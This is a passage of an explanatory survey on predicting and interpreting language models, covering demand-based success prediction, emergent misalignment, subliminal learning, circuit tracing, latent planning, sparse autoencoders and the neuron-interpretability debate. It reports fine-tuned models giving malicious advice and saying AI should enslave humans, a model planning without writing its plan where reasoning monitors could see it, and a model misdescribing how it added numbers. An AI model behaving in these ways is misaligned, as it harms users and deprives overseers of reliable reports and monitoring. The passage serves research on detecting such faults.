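People may predict a model's success poorly because they use the wrong information, so its success might still be predictable without looking inside it. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, give the best evidence that it is. They wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science, or working out what someone else believes. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. If a question demands 4 on one scale and the model's ability on that scale is 2, the model will probably fail, even if its abilities on the other scales exceed what the question demands.

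Zhou and colleagues had a language model give 18 ratings to each of 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and checked that its ratings agreed with human ones. They added a nineteenth number for how hard the answer was to guess. For each of 15 language models, they then trained a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees, to predict from these 19 numbers whether the model would answer a question correctly. The random forest had no access to the model's weights or activations.

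They tested it on unseen questions of familiar kinds, on whole tasks left out of its training, and on whole benchmarks left out of its training. A benchmark is a published collection of test questions, which may contain several tasks. They compared it with two methods that predicted success from the wording of the questions instead of their demands. One used a fine-tuned language model, which had been trained further on a smaller set of examples, and the other used numerical summaries of the words. The table gives the average AUROC across the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

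| What was new to the predictor | Demands of the question | Fine-tuned language model | Summaries of the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions only | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Whole tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The method based on demands lost some accuracy on unfamiliar material, but less than the others. Its predicted probabilities of success differed from the actual success rates by an average of about 1 percentage point on familiar material and 4 on new benchmarks. This makes it useful to a company choosing a model for a new task, which may need only a good estimate of the overall success rate.

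The method is less reliable for a single question. An AUROC of 0.75 means that, given one question the model answers correctly and one it gets wrong, the method ranks them in the wrong order a quarter of the time. The drop on new benchmarks was larger for models that reason before answering. For OpenAI's o1, the AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar material to 0.71 on new benchmarks, whereas for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues attribute much of the overall loss to gaps in their data, including a shortage of questions that even the best models get wrong, so more varied and harder questions might improve the predictions.

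People can also predict a model's errors by looking inside it. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trained probes on models' activations from before the models wrote anything, and the probes could predict whether the models would succeed. The probes' estimates of difficulty differed systematically from human judgements.

All these methods predict whether a model can do something, not what it will tend to do when several responses are within its abilities. For example, a model that can write secure code may still write code with a security vulnerability. Zhou and colleagues leave scales for such tendencies to future work.

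### Behaviour that surprised the experts

Betley and colleagues (2025) found that training language models on a narrow task changed their behaviour far outside it, an effect called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned models on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers programming requests with insecure code and does not mention the security flaws. When asked about other subjects, the models sometimes gave malicious advice or said that AI should enslave humans, although one would expect the training only to make them write bad code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model specialised in programming.

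On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, and the original GPT-4o gave none. Because the researchers selected the questions, this isn't an estimate of how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary use. The misaligned answers were too common to be stray errors, but most answers were still acceptable, so a person who asked the model two or three questions could easily have missed the new behaviour.

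The control conditions help to narrow down the cause. Models fine-tuned on secure code didn't become misaligned, so fine-tuning on code wasn't enough to produce the effect. Models fine-tuned on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes didn't become misaligned either, so the flaws in the code weren't enough on their own. The effect apparently required both insecure code and a user who didn't know the code was insecure. Someone who had examined only the code could not have told the harmful dataset from the educational one.

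Before publishing, Betley and colleagues asked other researchers to rate how surprising they would find each result in a long list that mixed the real findings with invented ones. The researchers rated the real findings as highly surprising. Asking before publication was sensible because people who already know a result tend to think they would have predicted it. But rating a result that someone else has described is easier than thinking of it unprompted, as a developer would have had to do, so the survey probably understates how hard the findings were to foresee.

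Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered subliminal learning, which is stranger because the training data contained nothing objectionable. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their method. The researchers instructed one model, the teacher, to display a trait such as an obsession with cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. They then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the results. The sequences contained no reference to cats, but the student sometimes acquired the obsession and began giving replies such as "Purrfect!"

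The transfer failed when teacher and student came from different base models. A toy network with two weights shows why that might matter. Suppose its number answers depend on w₁ + w₂ and its enthusiasm for cats depends on w₂ alone. Teacher and student both start with weights of 1 and 1, and the instruction to love cats has the same effect as raising the teacher's w₂ to 2. The teacher's number answer is now 3. Training the student to give 3 raises both its weights equally, to 1.5, which increases its enthusiasm for cats even though the training data never mentioned them. If the student were instead a network whose number answers depended on w₁ − w₂, the same training would lower its w₂ to −0.5 and reduce its enthusiasm for cats.

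Researchers still disagree about how general the effect is. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in a smaller Qwen model. Another team has reported it in one of Google's Gemma models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of additional ones. If that is right, the effect may pose little risk for developers who retrain all of a model's weights. However, the paper focuses on open models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Whether or not LoRA is the cause, a developer who read the training data would have found only numbers.

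Researchers found both effects by asking models questions and reading the answers, without looking inside the models. Any developer who knows about the effects can now test for them in the same way. Jones and colleagues also forecast rare harmful answers from outside, but only after specifying which answers to look for. Without looking inside a model, people can predict its average performance on familiar kinds of task fairly well, and its success on a particular question less well. They have not shown that they can foresee a kind of misconduct that nobody has thought to test for.

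## Case studies that recovered how a network computes something

Researchers have worked out, step by step, how a few networks perform a narrow task. The most complete account is of modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 + 7 makes 4 because the count restarts after 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to add numbers on a clock with 113 positions. They showed it 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums during training. It eventually got nearly all the others right too, and they set out to discover how.

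### Adding numbers by adding angles

The network had learned to turn numbers into angles and add the angles. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°, so 9 becomes 270° and 7 becomes 210°. Their sum is 480°, which is one full turn plus 120°, or 4 o'clock.

The network does not store an angle as a single number. It stores the position of the tip of the clock's hand, as a cosine (how far up the tip is) and a sine (how far to the right). To add two angles in this form, it relies on two identities from school trigonometry:

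cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b.

For 9 and 7, the cosines are 0 and −0.87, and the sines are −1 and −0.5. The identities give a cosine of −0.5 and a sine of 0.87, so the tip is below the centre and to the right, at 4 o'clock.

The network then scores every possible answer c by cos(a + b − c), which is 1 for the right answer and less for any other. On a 12-hour clock, an answer one hour off would score 0.87. With 113 positions, an answer one position off would score 0.998, which is hard to tell from 1. The network widens this gap by using five clocks at once, on which each added unit moves the hand by 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 positions. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer that is one too high scores about −2.

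Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account by removing parts of the computation. Deleting any of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss significantly, while deleting any other frequency did not. When they kept only the five, the loss fell by 70 per cent. When they removed the ten directions in the activations that carry the cosine and sine of each of the five frequencies, the network did worse than random guessing. In an especially strict test, they replaced 433 of the network's 512 neurons with formulas taken from their explanation. This raised the loss by only 3 per cent and left the accuracy unchanged.

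Knowing the mechanism also made it possible to detect progress that testing had missed. The network first memorised its training examples and failed on other sums, then improved abruptly after about 10,000 passes through the data, a pattern researchers call grokking. By measuring how much the network relied on the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues found that the general method had been forming since about pass 1,400, while the test results stayed flat. However, they could not predict when the jump would come.

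### A different method with the same answers

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that similar networks can solve the same task in another way. Which method a network used depended on attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the input. Attention also lets a network multiply one input by another, as the identities above require. Zhong and colleagues trained two networks on a clock with 59 positions, one with normal attention and one with fixed attention. Both placed the numbers on a circle, but the network with fixed attention averaged the two points instead of adding their angles.

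On a 12-hour clock, the point halfway between 9 and 7 lies in the direction of 8, as does the point halfway between 10 and 6. The point halfway between 1 and 3 lies in the opposite direction, toward 2. All three pairs add up to 4 on the clock, and their halfway points fall on the line through 2 and 8. Every other total has its own line, so the network can find the answer from the line nearest to the halfway point. Zhong and colleagues call this the pizza algorithm because the lines divide the disc into slices, and they call the earlier algorithm the clock.

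The pizza method has a weak spot. The numbers 11 and 5 also make 4, but they sit opposite each other, so their halfway point is the centre, where all the lines cross. More generally, the score of the right answer shrinks by the factor

|cos((a − b)/2)|,

which is 0.87 for 9 and 7, 0.5 for 10 and 6, and 0 for 11 and 5. Under the clock method, the gap between the two numbers makes no difference. Networks that use the pizza method make up for the weakness by combining several circles with different spacings. With one circle, the network with fixed attention got 32.8 per cent of sums right, and with three it got 91.4 per cent.

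Both complete networks answered every sum correctly, so test scores could not distinguish them, but the factor above could. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the network with fixed attention, the pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in its outputs and the clock formula for 75 per cent. Testing only one explanation can therefore be misleading, since the clock formula's 75 per cent might have looked like a decent fit on its own.

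Zhong and colleagues also trained many more networks, varying the strength of attention and the width of the layers. By their strict standard, only 34 per cent of one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, as did between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more tangled curves, and the researchers left analysing those networks for later.

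Some later work plays down the difference between the clock and pizza methods. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) proposes that both perform the same overall operation, combining two positions on a circle into one, and differ only in the intermediate steps. Whether two networks share an algorithm therefore depends partly on the level of description. Predicting errors requires the more detailed level, because only the pizza method has trouble with numbers opposite each other on the circle. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) found the angle method in recurrent networks, an older type of network, as well.

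### Tracing one answer through a language model

A commercial language model is far too large for anyone to work through its weights in this way. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) instead traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model their employer Anthropic released in October 2024, produced individual answers. They drew attribution graphs, diagrams that show which features contributed to an answer and by how much. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) explain the method in *Circuit Tracing*.

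The researchers first train a substitute for the model's layers of neurons, called a cross-layer transcoder. It learns to reproduce the layers' output using features, with only about a hundred active for each word or word fragment. It resembles a sparse autoencoder but imitates what a layer does to its input instead of reconstructing one set of activations. The substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. A substitute only approximates the original. In a smaller test model, the best one picked the same next word as the original for half of the prompts that remained after Ameisen and colleagues excluded the easy ones.

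They then correct the substitute for one particular prompt by copying the attention patterns from the original model and, wherever the substitute's output is off, adding the difference as an error term. This guarantees that the corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original, so the match doesn't show that the two work in the same way. The error terms also have no interpretation.

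Next, the researchers calculate how strongly each feature influences later ones by multiplying its activation by the weight of the connection. In an invented example, a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 and a connection of weight 0.6 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin". A feature for naming a capital has an activation of 1.5 and a connection of weight 0.4 to the same "Austin" feature. They contribute 1.2 and 0.6, so Texas supplies two thirds of the total. A short prompt can produce millions of these connections. The researchers discard the least influential features, typically keeping a tenth of them, which explains about 80 per cent of the behaviour. They then sort the features they kept into groups by hand.

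The graph is a hypothesis about the original model, so the last step is to test it there. Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". The graph showed a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin, and a shortcut that skipped Texas. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". They consider such changes in the final output the best evidence, because their method of intervening guarantees that some of the internal effects will match the graph.

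The researchers estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, the graphs covered only a small fraction of what the model was doing. A graph traces the information that attention moves from one word to another, but it can't explain why attention moves it, because the researchers copied the attention patterns instead of deriving them.

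### Two routes to 95

When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, it used two paths at once. One path estimated the size of the answer, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 leading to a feature for a sum near 92. The other path computed only the last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 led to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together the two paths gave 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

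Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. But when the researchers traced the answer 95 in that conversation, they found the same two paths as before. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add through a separate process. The model's account left out the paths the researchers could see, but they cannot strictly rule out that it carries a 1 somewhere, because the graph leaves part of the computation unexplained.

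The feature for 6 and 9 was also active when the model was predicting the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, although the text didn't ask for a sum. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Testing the model only on sums would have given little reason to connect them with its citations.

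### Rhymes planned ahead

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku can plan a rhyme before it writes the line. Because the model writes one word at a time, they had expected it to look for a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. Given "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line that led naturally to "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, they activated features for a word of their own choosing, and the model ended its line with that word 70 per cent of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the substitute model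 they used to study it lacked the right features.

A model that plans without writing the plan down could pursue a hidden aim without alerting anyone who monitors its written reasoning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give that reason for studying such planning in Qwen-3, a family of open models. They require a plan both to cause the later word and to shape the words leading up to it. The largest model they traced, with 14 billion parameters, met both conditions in a very simple case. Asked to complete "Someone who handles financial records is", it wrote "an" because it was going to write "accountant". Removing the internal features representing "accountant" made "an" less likely.

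The same model did not do this with rhymes. Activating the features for a different rhyme changed the last word fairly often, but the words before it did not lead up to the new rhyme any better than the original words had. Ameisen works at Anthropic, so this check isn't fully independent, although the result is less favourable to the original claim than one might expect from a colleague.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested three families of open models by copying activations from one poem into another with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, copying the activations at the line break changed the rhyme in 63 per cent of completions at the most effective layer. It had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, even though a probe could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the same place. Those two models kept relying on the last word of the first line while they wrote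 the second. All three models would have seemed to plan alike if they had been tested only with probes.

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, found no sign that four much smaller models plan their rhymes at the line break. When he activated a feature that promotes a particular word there, that word became the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme did not change. He calls this a boundary condition, not a refutation. His method finds features by the words they promote, so it could miss a plan stored in another form. Nobody outside Anthropic has been able to fully repeat the original experiment, because the model and its substitute are both proprietary. On present evidence, some models plan at the line break, but a model can write rhymes without doing so.

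### How alien the recovered methods are

Many people know by heart that 6 and 9 make 15, and Claude 3.5 Haiku has apparently memorised a similar table, but few people would combine it with a separate estimate of the total instead of carrying. The modular addition network uses textbook trigonometry for a task that people normally do without it. People could follow both methods once someone had found them, but they would probably not have guessed them.

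Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku used largely the same features when asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, the model produced a synonym in all three languages.

However, these cases can't show that networks are mostly intelligible, because researchers publish the computations they manage to describe. If networks also used thoroughly alien methods, those methods would most likely appear in the three quarters of prompts that gave no satisfying graph, or in the networks that Zhong and colleagues set aside for not using circles.

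A more general reason to expect familiar concepts is that different learners may converge on the same ones. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed that the world contains natural abstractions, concepts that many kinds of minds would arrive at because they summarise the world well. In 2024, Huh and colleagues made a related claim about neural networks, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises it as the claim that increasingly capable models approach a shared statistical representation of the world, even if they differ in design or learn from different kinds of data.

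One way to test this hypothesis is to check whether two models represent the same things as similar. Suppose a vision model represents a photograph of a dog most similarly to photographs of a wolf, a fox and a cat, while a language model represents the dog photograph's caption most similarly to the captions for the wolf, the fox and a bone. Two of the three nearest neighbours match. If the hypothesis is right, the average overlap across many photographs should rise with the models' ability.

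*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models can score higher on such comparisons merely because they are larger. For instance, researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, and more layers mean more chances of a good match by luck. Gröger and colleagues estimated the effect of chance by shuffling the data and corrected for it. Most of the apparent convergence then disappeared on measures that compare the whole arrangement of the data. The models still tended to place the same items close together, but not at the same distances.

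Researchers still disagree about whether different models converge on the same representations. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that correcting the best match across layers can itself remove the global trend, so they consider the question open. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the models are converging to. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that researchers must first specify which differences between two representations to ignore, because almost any two will match on a limited sample if the standard is loose enough, while models of different sizes generally can't match at all if it is very strict. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from the similarities,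 some of which may be spurious.

The best-supported claim is therefore only that, as models become more capable, they become more similar in which things they represent as alike. This would help researchers transfer feature labels from one model to another. It would help them less in working out what a model does with those features, since the clock and pizza networks both placed numbers on a circle but then performed different computations on them. Two models' representations can also match on the photographs in a test but differ on more unusual inputs, which may be the ones that matter for safety.

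### Chosen examples and long hours

Nanda and colleagues could check their explanation against every sum the network could be given. Nobody can do that for a language model, and an attribution graph covers only one answer to one prompt. Researchers have since extended attribution graphs to image generators, where each graph covers even less. A graph in *DifFRACT* (2026) explains one feature at one position and one step of generating an image.

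The choice of task also depends on what the tools can detect. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) looked for subjects other than rhyme in which the same test could locate planning, and found none. Writing code and describing food did not produce features distinct enough to use. Models may well plan in those areas too, but the evidence comes from poetry because rhyming sounds form clear groups. Lindsey and colleagues also describe their examples as a biased sample, though they tried to choose the cases before running the follow-up experiments, which at least kept them from selecting cases based on those results.

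The work is also slow. Nanda and colleagues say that analysing even their small network took a lot of manual effort and that larger ones would need automated methods. Tracing has since become faster. Lindsey and colleagues write that a trained person can usually see the overall picture in a graph within one or two hours, when the method works. Tracing 10,000 answers at one hour each would still take a full-time researcher about five years. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), human experts still derive the final circuit from the graph.

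Lindsey and colleagues hope that such tracing will one day help find deception or hidden goals. For now, they see "a very significant likelihood" that it would miss the computation that matters, so a search that found nothing wrong would be only weak evidence that a model is safe.

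## Attempts to list everything a network represents

An attribution graph explains a single answer. Other researchers have tried to list everything a network represents, so that developers could search the list for anything dangerous. They disagree about what the entries should be, and much of the argument concerns the neuron mentioned earlier that seemed to respond to both cats and cars. It is in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from Google, and Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described it in *Zoom In* (2020). A list of such neurons would be little use, because a reader couldn't tell from the entry "cat or car" which of the two the network had detected.

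Olah, Cammarata and colleagues suspected the network was saving space. They had also found a neuron that detected only cars, and the next layer spread its signal over neurons that mainly detected dogs. Many researchers accepted this interpretation and began looking for better units than neurons. In October 2026 Cammarata announced that he no longer believed it.

### Five features in two neurons

The space-saving explanation, superposition, depends on geometry. Suppose a network has only two neurons but needs to represent five features: dog, apple, heart, train and rain. It can give each one a direction in the plane, 72° from the next:

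dog (1, 0), apple (0.31, 0.95), heart (−0.81, 0.59), train (−0.81, −0.59), rain (0.31, −0.95).

When only the dog feature is active, the neurons' activations are (1, 0). Multiplying these by each direction, as a probe does, gives 1 for dog, 0.31 for apple and rain, and −0.81 for heart and train. The 0.31 is the cosine of 72° and measures how much neighbouring features interfere. The network can remove the interference by subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero, which leaves 0.69 for dog and 0 for the other four.

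This stops working when certain features are active together. A text about a dog and a heart produces (1, 0) + (−0.81, 0.59) = (0.19, 0.59), the same as the apple feature alone at strength 0.62. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes the same confusion in a similar diagram. The confusion is less frequent when features are rarer. If each is active 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, an active feature is accompanied by at least one of the other four about 4 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99⁴), compared with 94 per cent if each is active half the time. Superposition therefore suits a network that, like a language model, has to represent many things but only a few at a time.

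Superposition makes neurons polysemantic, so a positive activation of the first neuron above could mean dog, apple or rain. But neurons can be polysemantic for other reasons, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. Suppose two features share two neurons, with directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere, and there is a neuron available for each. Both neurons still respond to both features. The cat-and-car neuron alone therefore couldn't show that InceptionV1 had more features than neurons to represent them.

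### Separating the features with a second network

If features overlap, an inventory has to list directions instead of neurons. To find them, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations x as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. It first calculates

f = ReLU(Wx + b),

where f lists how active each feature is, W and b are learned in training, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. It then multiplies each feature's activity by that feature's direction and adds up the results to get x̂, its reconstruction of x. Training minimises

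loss = |x − x̂|² + λΣ|f|.

The reconstruction error, |x − x̂|², keeps the list of features faithful to the activations, and the penalty, λΣ|f|, keeps the list short. Without the penalty, training would not favour one faithful list over another. For example, an apple of strength 1 produces the activations (0.31, 0.95), but so do a dog and a heart of strength 1.62 each. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 for the apple and 0.32 for the dog and heart, so training favours the apple.

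The penalty also distorts the result slightly. In this example, the loss is lowest when the autoencoder gives the apple a value of 0.95 instead of 1. A larger λ would give shorter lists and worse reconstructions. The formula doesn't name the features, so someone still has to read the texts that activate each one and work out what they have in common.

At Anthropic, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues applied the method to a very small transformer (*Towards Monosemanticity*, 2023). From a layer of 512 neurons they extracted more than 4,000 features, including ones for Arabic script, DNA sequences and legal language. The neuron that best matched the Arabic feature responded to a mixture of languages other than English, so a list of neurons would have missed the feature that the autoencoder found. But when the researchers trained larger dictionaries, some features split into several narrower ones,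 so the number of features they found depended partly on how many they had allowed.

In 2024 Anthropic trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its commercial models. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it. When the researchers held this feature's activation at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. Other features responded to deception, flattery and security flaws in code.

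The researchers warned against reading too much into those features. A model may have a feature for lying because it has read about lies, so the feature doesn't show that the model lies to its users. They also knew the inventory was incomplete. The model could name all the London boroughs, but they found features for only about 60 per cent of them. Rare concepts are especially easy to miss, because leaving out something that appears once in a billion words barely changes the average reconstruction error. That is a serious gap if the inventory is meant to reveal a dangerous tendency that is seldom active. Olah, quoted in Hyperdimensional, has warned that much of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

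Enthusiasm faded over the next year or so. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts that different teams produced different maps of the same model, and that features were vaguer than their labels. A feature labelled "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text apparently unrelated to religion. The maps also generally failed to beat simpler methods at practical tasks such as detecting lies. Even sparse autoencoders trained on networks with random weights can do well on common summary measures, so a good score doesn't show that a feature reflects anything the network has learned.

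Some of what networks represent may not fit a list of directions. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* describes a model of a car on a hill. Researchers moved in a straight line between the activations for two positions of the car. The output became garbled along the way, and sometimes the car jumped to an unrelated position. If the model stored position along a single direction, the car should have passed smoothly through the places in between. Straight lines also fail in the modular addition network, because a line between opposite numbers on its circle passes through the centre, where there is no number.

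### A feature behind emergent misalignment

Even an incomplete inventory can help explain a particular fault. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers studied versions of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on a narrow set of bad answers. They ran a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations before and after that training and looked for the features whose activity had risen most. They then steered the model with these features to find out which affected its behaviour.

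The researchers called the most influential feature the "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text it responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding its direction to the original model produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made such answers less common. This suggests that training on insecure code affected answers on other subjects by strengthening a general representation of a bad character, which the model had already learned from its earlier training text. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored good behaviour.

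The steering makes this better evidence than the label alone. However, the researchers knew in advance which models were misaligned, so they could compare those models with the original. A developer who doesn't suspect a fault would have to notice one unusual feature among millions.

### Labels written by a language model

No team of people could read the examples for millions of features or neurons. In 2023 Cammarata and others at OpenAI used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. They showed GPT-4 passages with one neuron's activation marked on each word, and asked it to describe what the neuron responded to. They then gave GPT-4 only the description and new passages, and asked it to predict the activations. They scored each description by the correlation between the predicted activations and the real ones.

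For 1.7 per cent of the neurons, the score was above 0.7, so the description accounted for at least about half of the variation in the activations (0.7² = 0.49). This test is demanding, because even a correct description can score lower. Suppose a neuron responds only to words beginning with "pr", with an activation of 1 for "prince", 2 for "print" and 9 for "proof", and 0 for three other words. The description "words beginning with pr" is correct, but if GPT-4 predicts 10 for each "pr" word and 0 for the rest, the correlation is only 0.62.

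The low figure could therefore mean that individual neurons responded to several unrelated things, that GPT-4 described them badly, or that a correct description was too coarse to predict the strength of each activation. Many researchers took it as further evidence of the first explanation.

### From cats and cars to a V shape

On 15 October 2026, Cammarata published a different interpretation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company valued at $1.25 billion in February, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He had looked again at the images that activate the cat-and-car neuron for one thing they might all share. He concluded that the neuron detects a V shape, which appears both in a cat's pointed face and in the front of a car.

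That reading can be tested on other images. The neuron also responds to fox faces, V-shaped flames and pool tables, but Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it doesn't respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. A neuron for animals and vehicles should have responded to the dobermann and not to the pool table.

Cammarata also says that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons that detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. He and Olah once saw a car signal passing into dog neurons. If he is right about the shared pose, those neurons may have been detecting something that a car and a dog seen from the same angle have in common, and the car signal may not have been hidden there to save space.

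His strongest evidence against superposition in image networks comes from InceptionV1's last layer, where researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons. He reports that later improvements in network design make 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret, with no change in the model's size or training data. If a network of the same size can have interpretable neurons, a shortage of neurons can't explain why the original's were so hard to interpret. This is weaker evidence about language models, which have to represent far more things than a network that sorts photographs into categories.

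Cammarata proposes that the neurons that still seem to mix meanings result from recursive generalisation, in which a neuron first learns one pattern and then branches out to related ones during training. His example is a neuron in a language model that detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would think them unrelated. The neuron has the same effect on later layers whichever phrase activates it, so it makes sense for training to group phrases that call for the same response. He has come to think of a neuron less as a noun than as a gate that lets only some information through.

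In another model, he found a neuron that responded to "pr", to scrambled-looking web addresses and to some Bengali text. These were all related, though at first he thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture. When he decoded the addresses, which were in Base64, a code for writing data as ordinary characters, he found "pr" words. The Bengali text was also related to "pr" words.

Superposition and recursive generalisation make different predictions about which concepts share a neuron. Under superposition, as Cammarata describes it, many other combinations would have worked almost as well, so a particular combination means very little. Under recursive generalisation, neurons branch out from one idea to the next, so the combinations should make sense and similar ones should appear in other models. *Signal in the Noise* (Gong et al., 2026) provides some evidence on this. Gong and colleagues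 found unexpected patterns of interference shared by two small models, and used them to change the behaviour of larger models, including Llama-3.1-70B, without access to the larger models' internals. The patterns are therefore not purely random. But the paper describes the organisation behind them as only weakly aligned with intuition, so it may be hard to interpret.

### What the percentages count

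Cammarata applied his new approach to language models using current AI tools, which can examine a neuron's activations, propose a description and test it. The results look much better than those from 2023.

| Audit | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | Neurons whose description predicted their activations with a correlation above 0.7 | 1.7 per cent of 307,200 |
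| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Neurons with one main meaning | About 70 per cent of a random 500 |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron poles with one main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90 per cent |

In Qwen3-32B, another 7 per cent of poles had two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. Cammarata calls this audit preliminary.

The sample of 500 is large enough that, if 70 per cent of it had one main meaning, the figure for the whole of GPT-2 XL should lie between about 66 and 74 per cent. But the two audits of GPT-2 XL used different standards. A neuron with one main meaning can still fail the 2023 test, as the "pr" example shows, or can have several minor meanings as well. Some of the rise from 1.7 to 70 per cent may reflect better tools, but nobody can tell how much without applying the same standard to both sets of descriptions. The blogger thezvi points out in *I Can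 See Everything* that the step from 1.7 to 90 per cent isn't a like-for-like comparison either, and it also involves a different model.

The figure for Qwen3-32B also uses a different unit. A neuron in a recent language model typically multiplies two numbers, so its activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate pole. A neuron that was positive for chess and negative for soup would count as two clean poles, though most people would call it polysemantic. If 90 per cent of poles were clean and the two poles of a neuron were independent, about 81 per cent of neurons would have two clean poles, and some of those neurons would still combine two unrelated meanings.

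Researchers also risk finding a common theme in any set of items. Hyperdimensional illustrates recursive generalisation with an imaginary neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin, and suggests that the common theme is things manufactured in Italy. That could be a real discovery, but a clever person, or a language model instructed to find a theme, could probably suggest one for six items picked at random. The description becomes convincing only if it correctly predicts that the neuron will respond to Italian coffee machines and ignore Japanese sports cars.

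Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition and now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, makes a similar objection. IBTimes UK reports that he considers Cammarata's definition of a single-meaning neuron too loose and thinks several of the examples still look polysemantic. He also still believes superposition is real, according to *Yapay zekanın içini okumak mümkün olabilir! Yapay zekanın kara kutusu açılıyor mu?* in the Turkish newspaper Takvim.

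As a partial answer, Cammarata thinks researchers should treat a neuron with two or three meanings as one neuron with a few grouped meanings, because the network groups things that are similar in its computation. He also says in the essay that calling a neuron polysemantic often describes the observer more than the neuron. This is reasonable when someone can identify the similarity and test it. Otherwise, no mixture of meanings could count as a counterexample to the theory, because there could always be an explanation that nobody has found.

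### The technical paper and a first check

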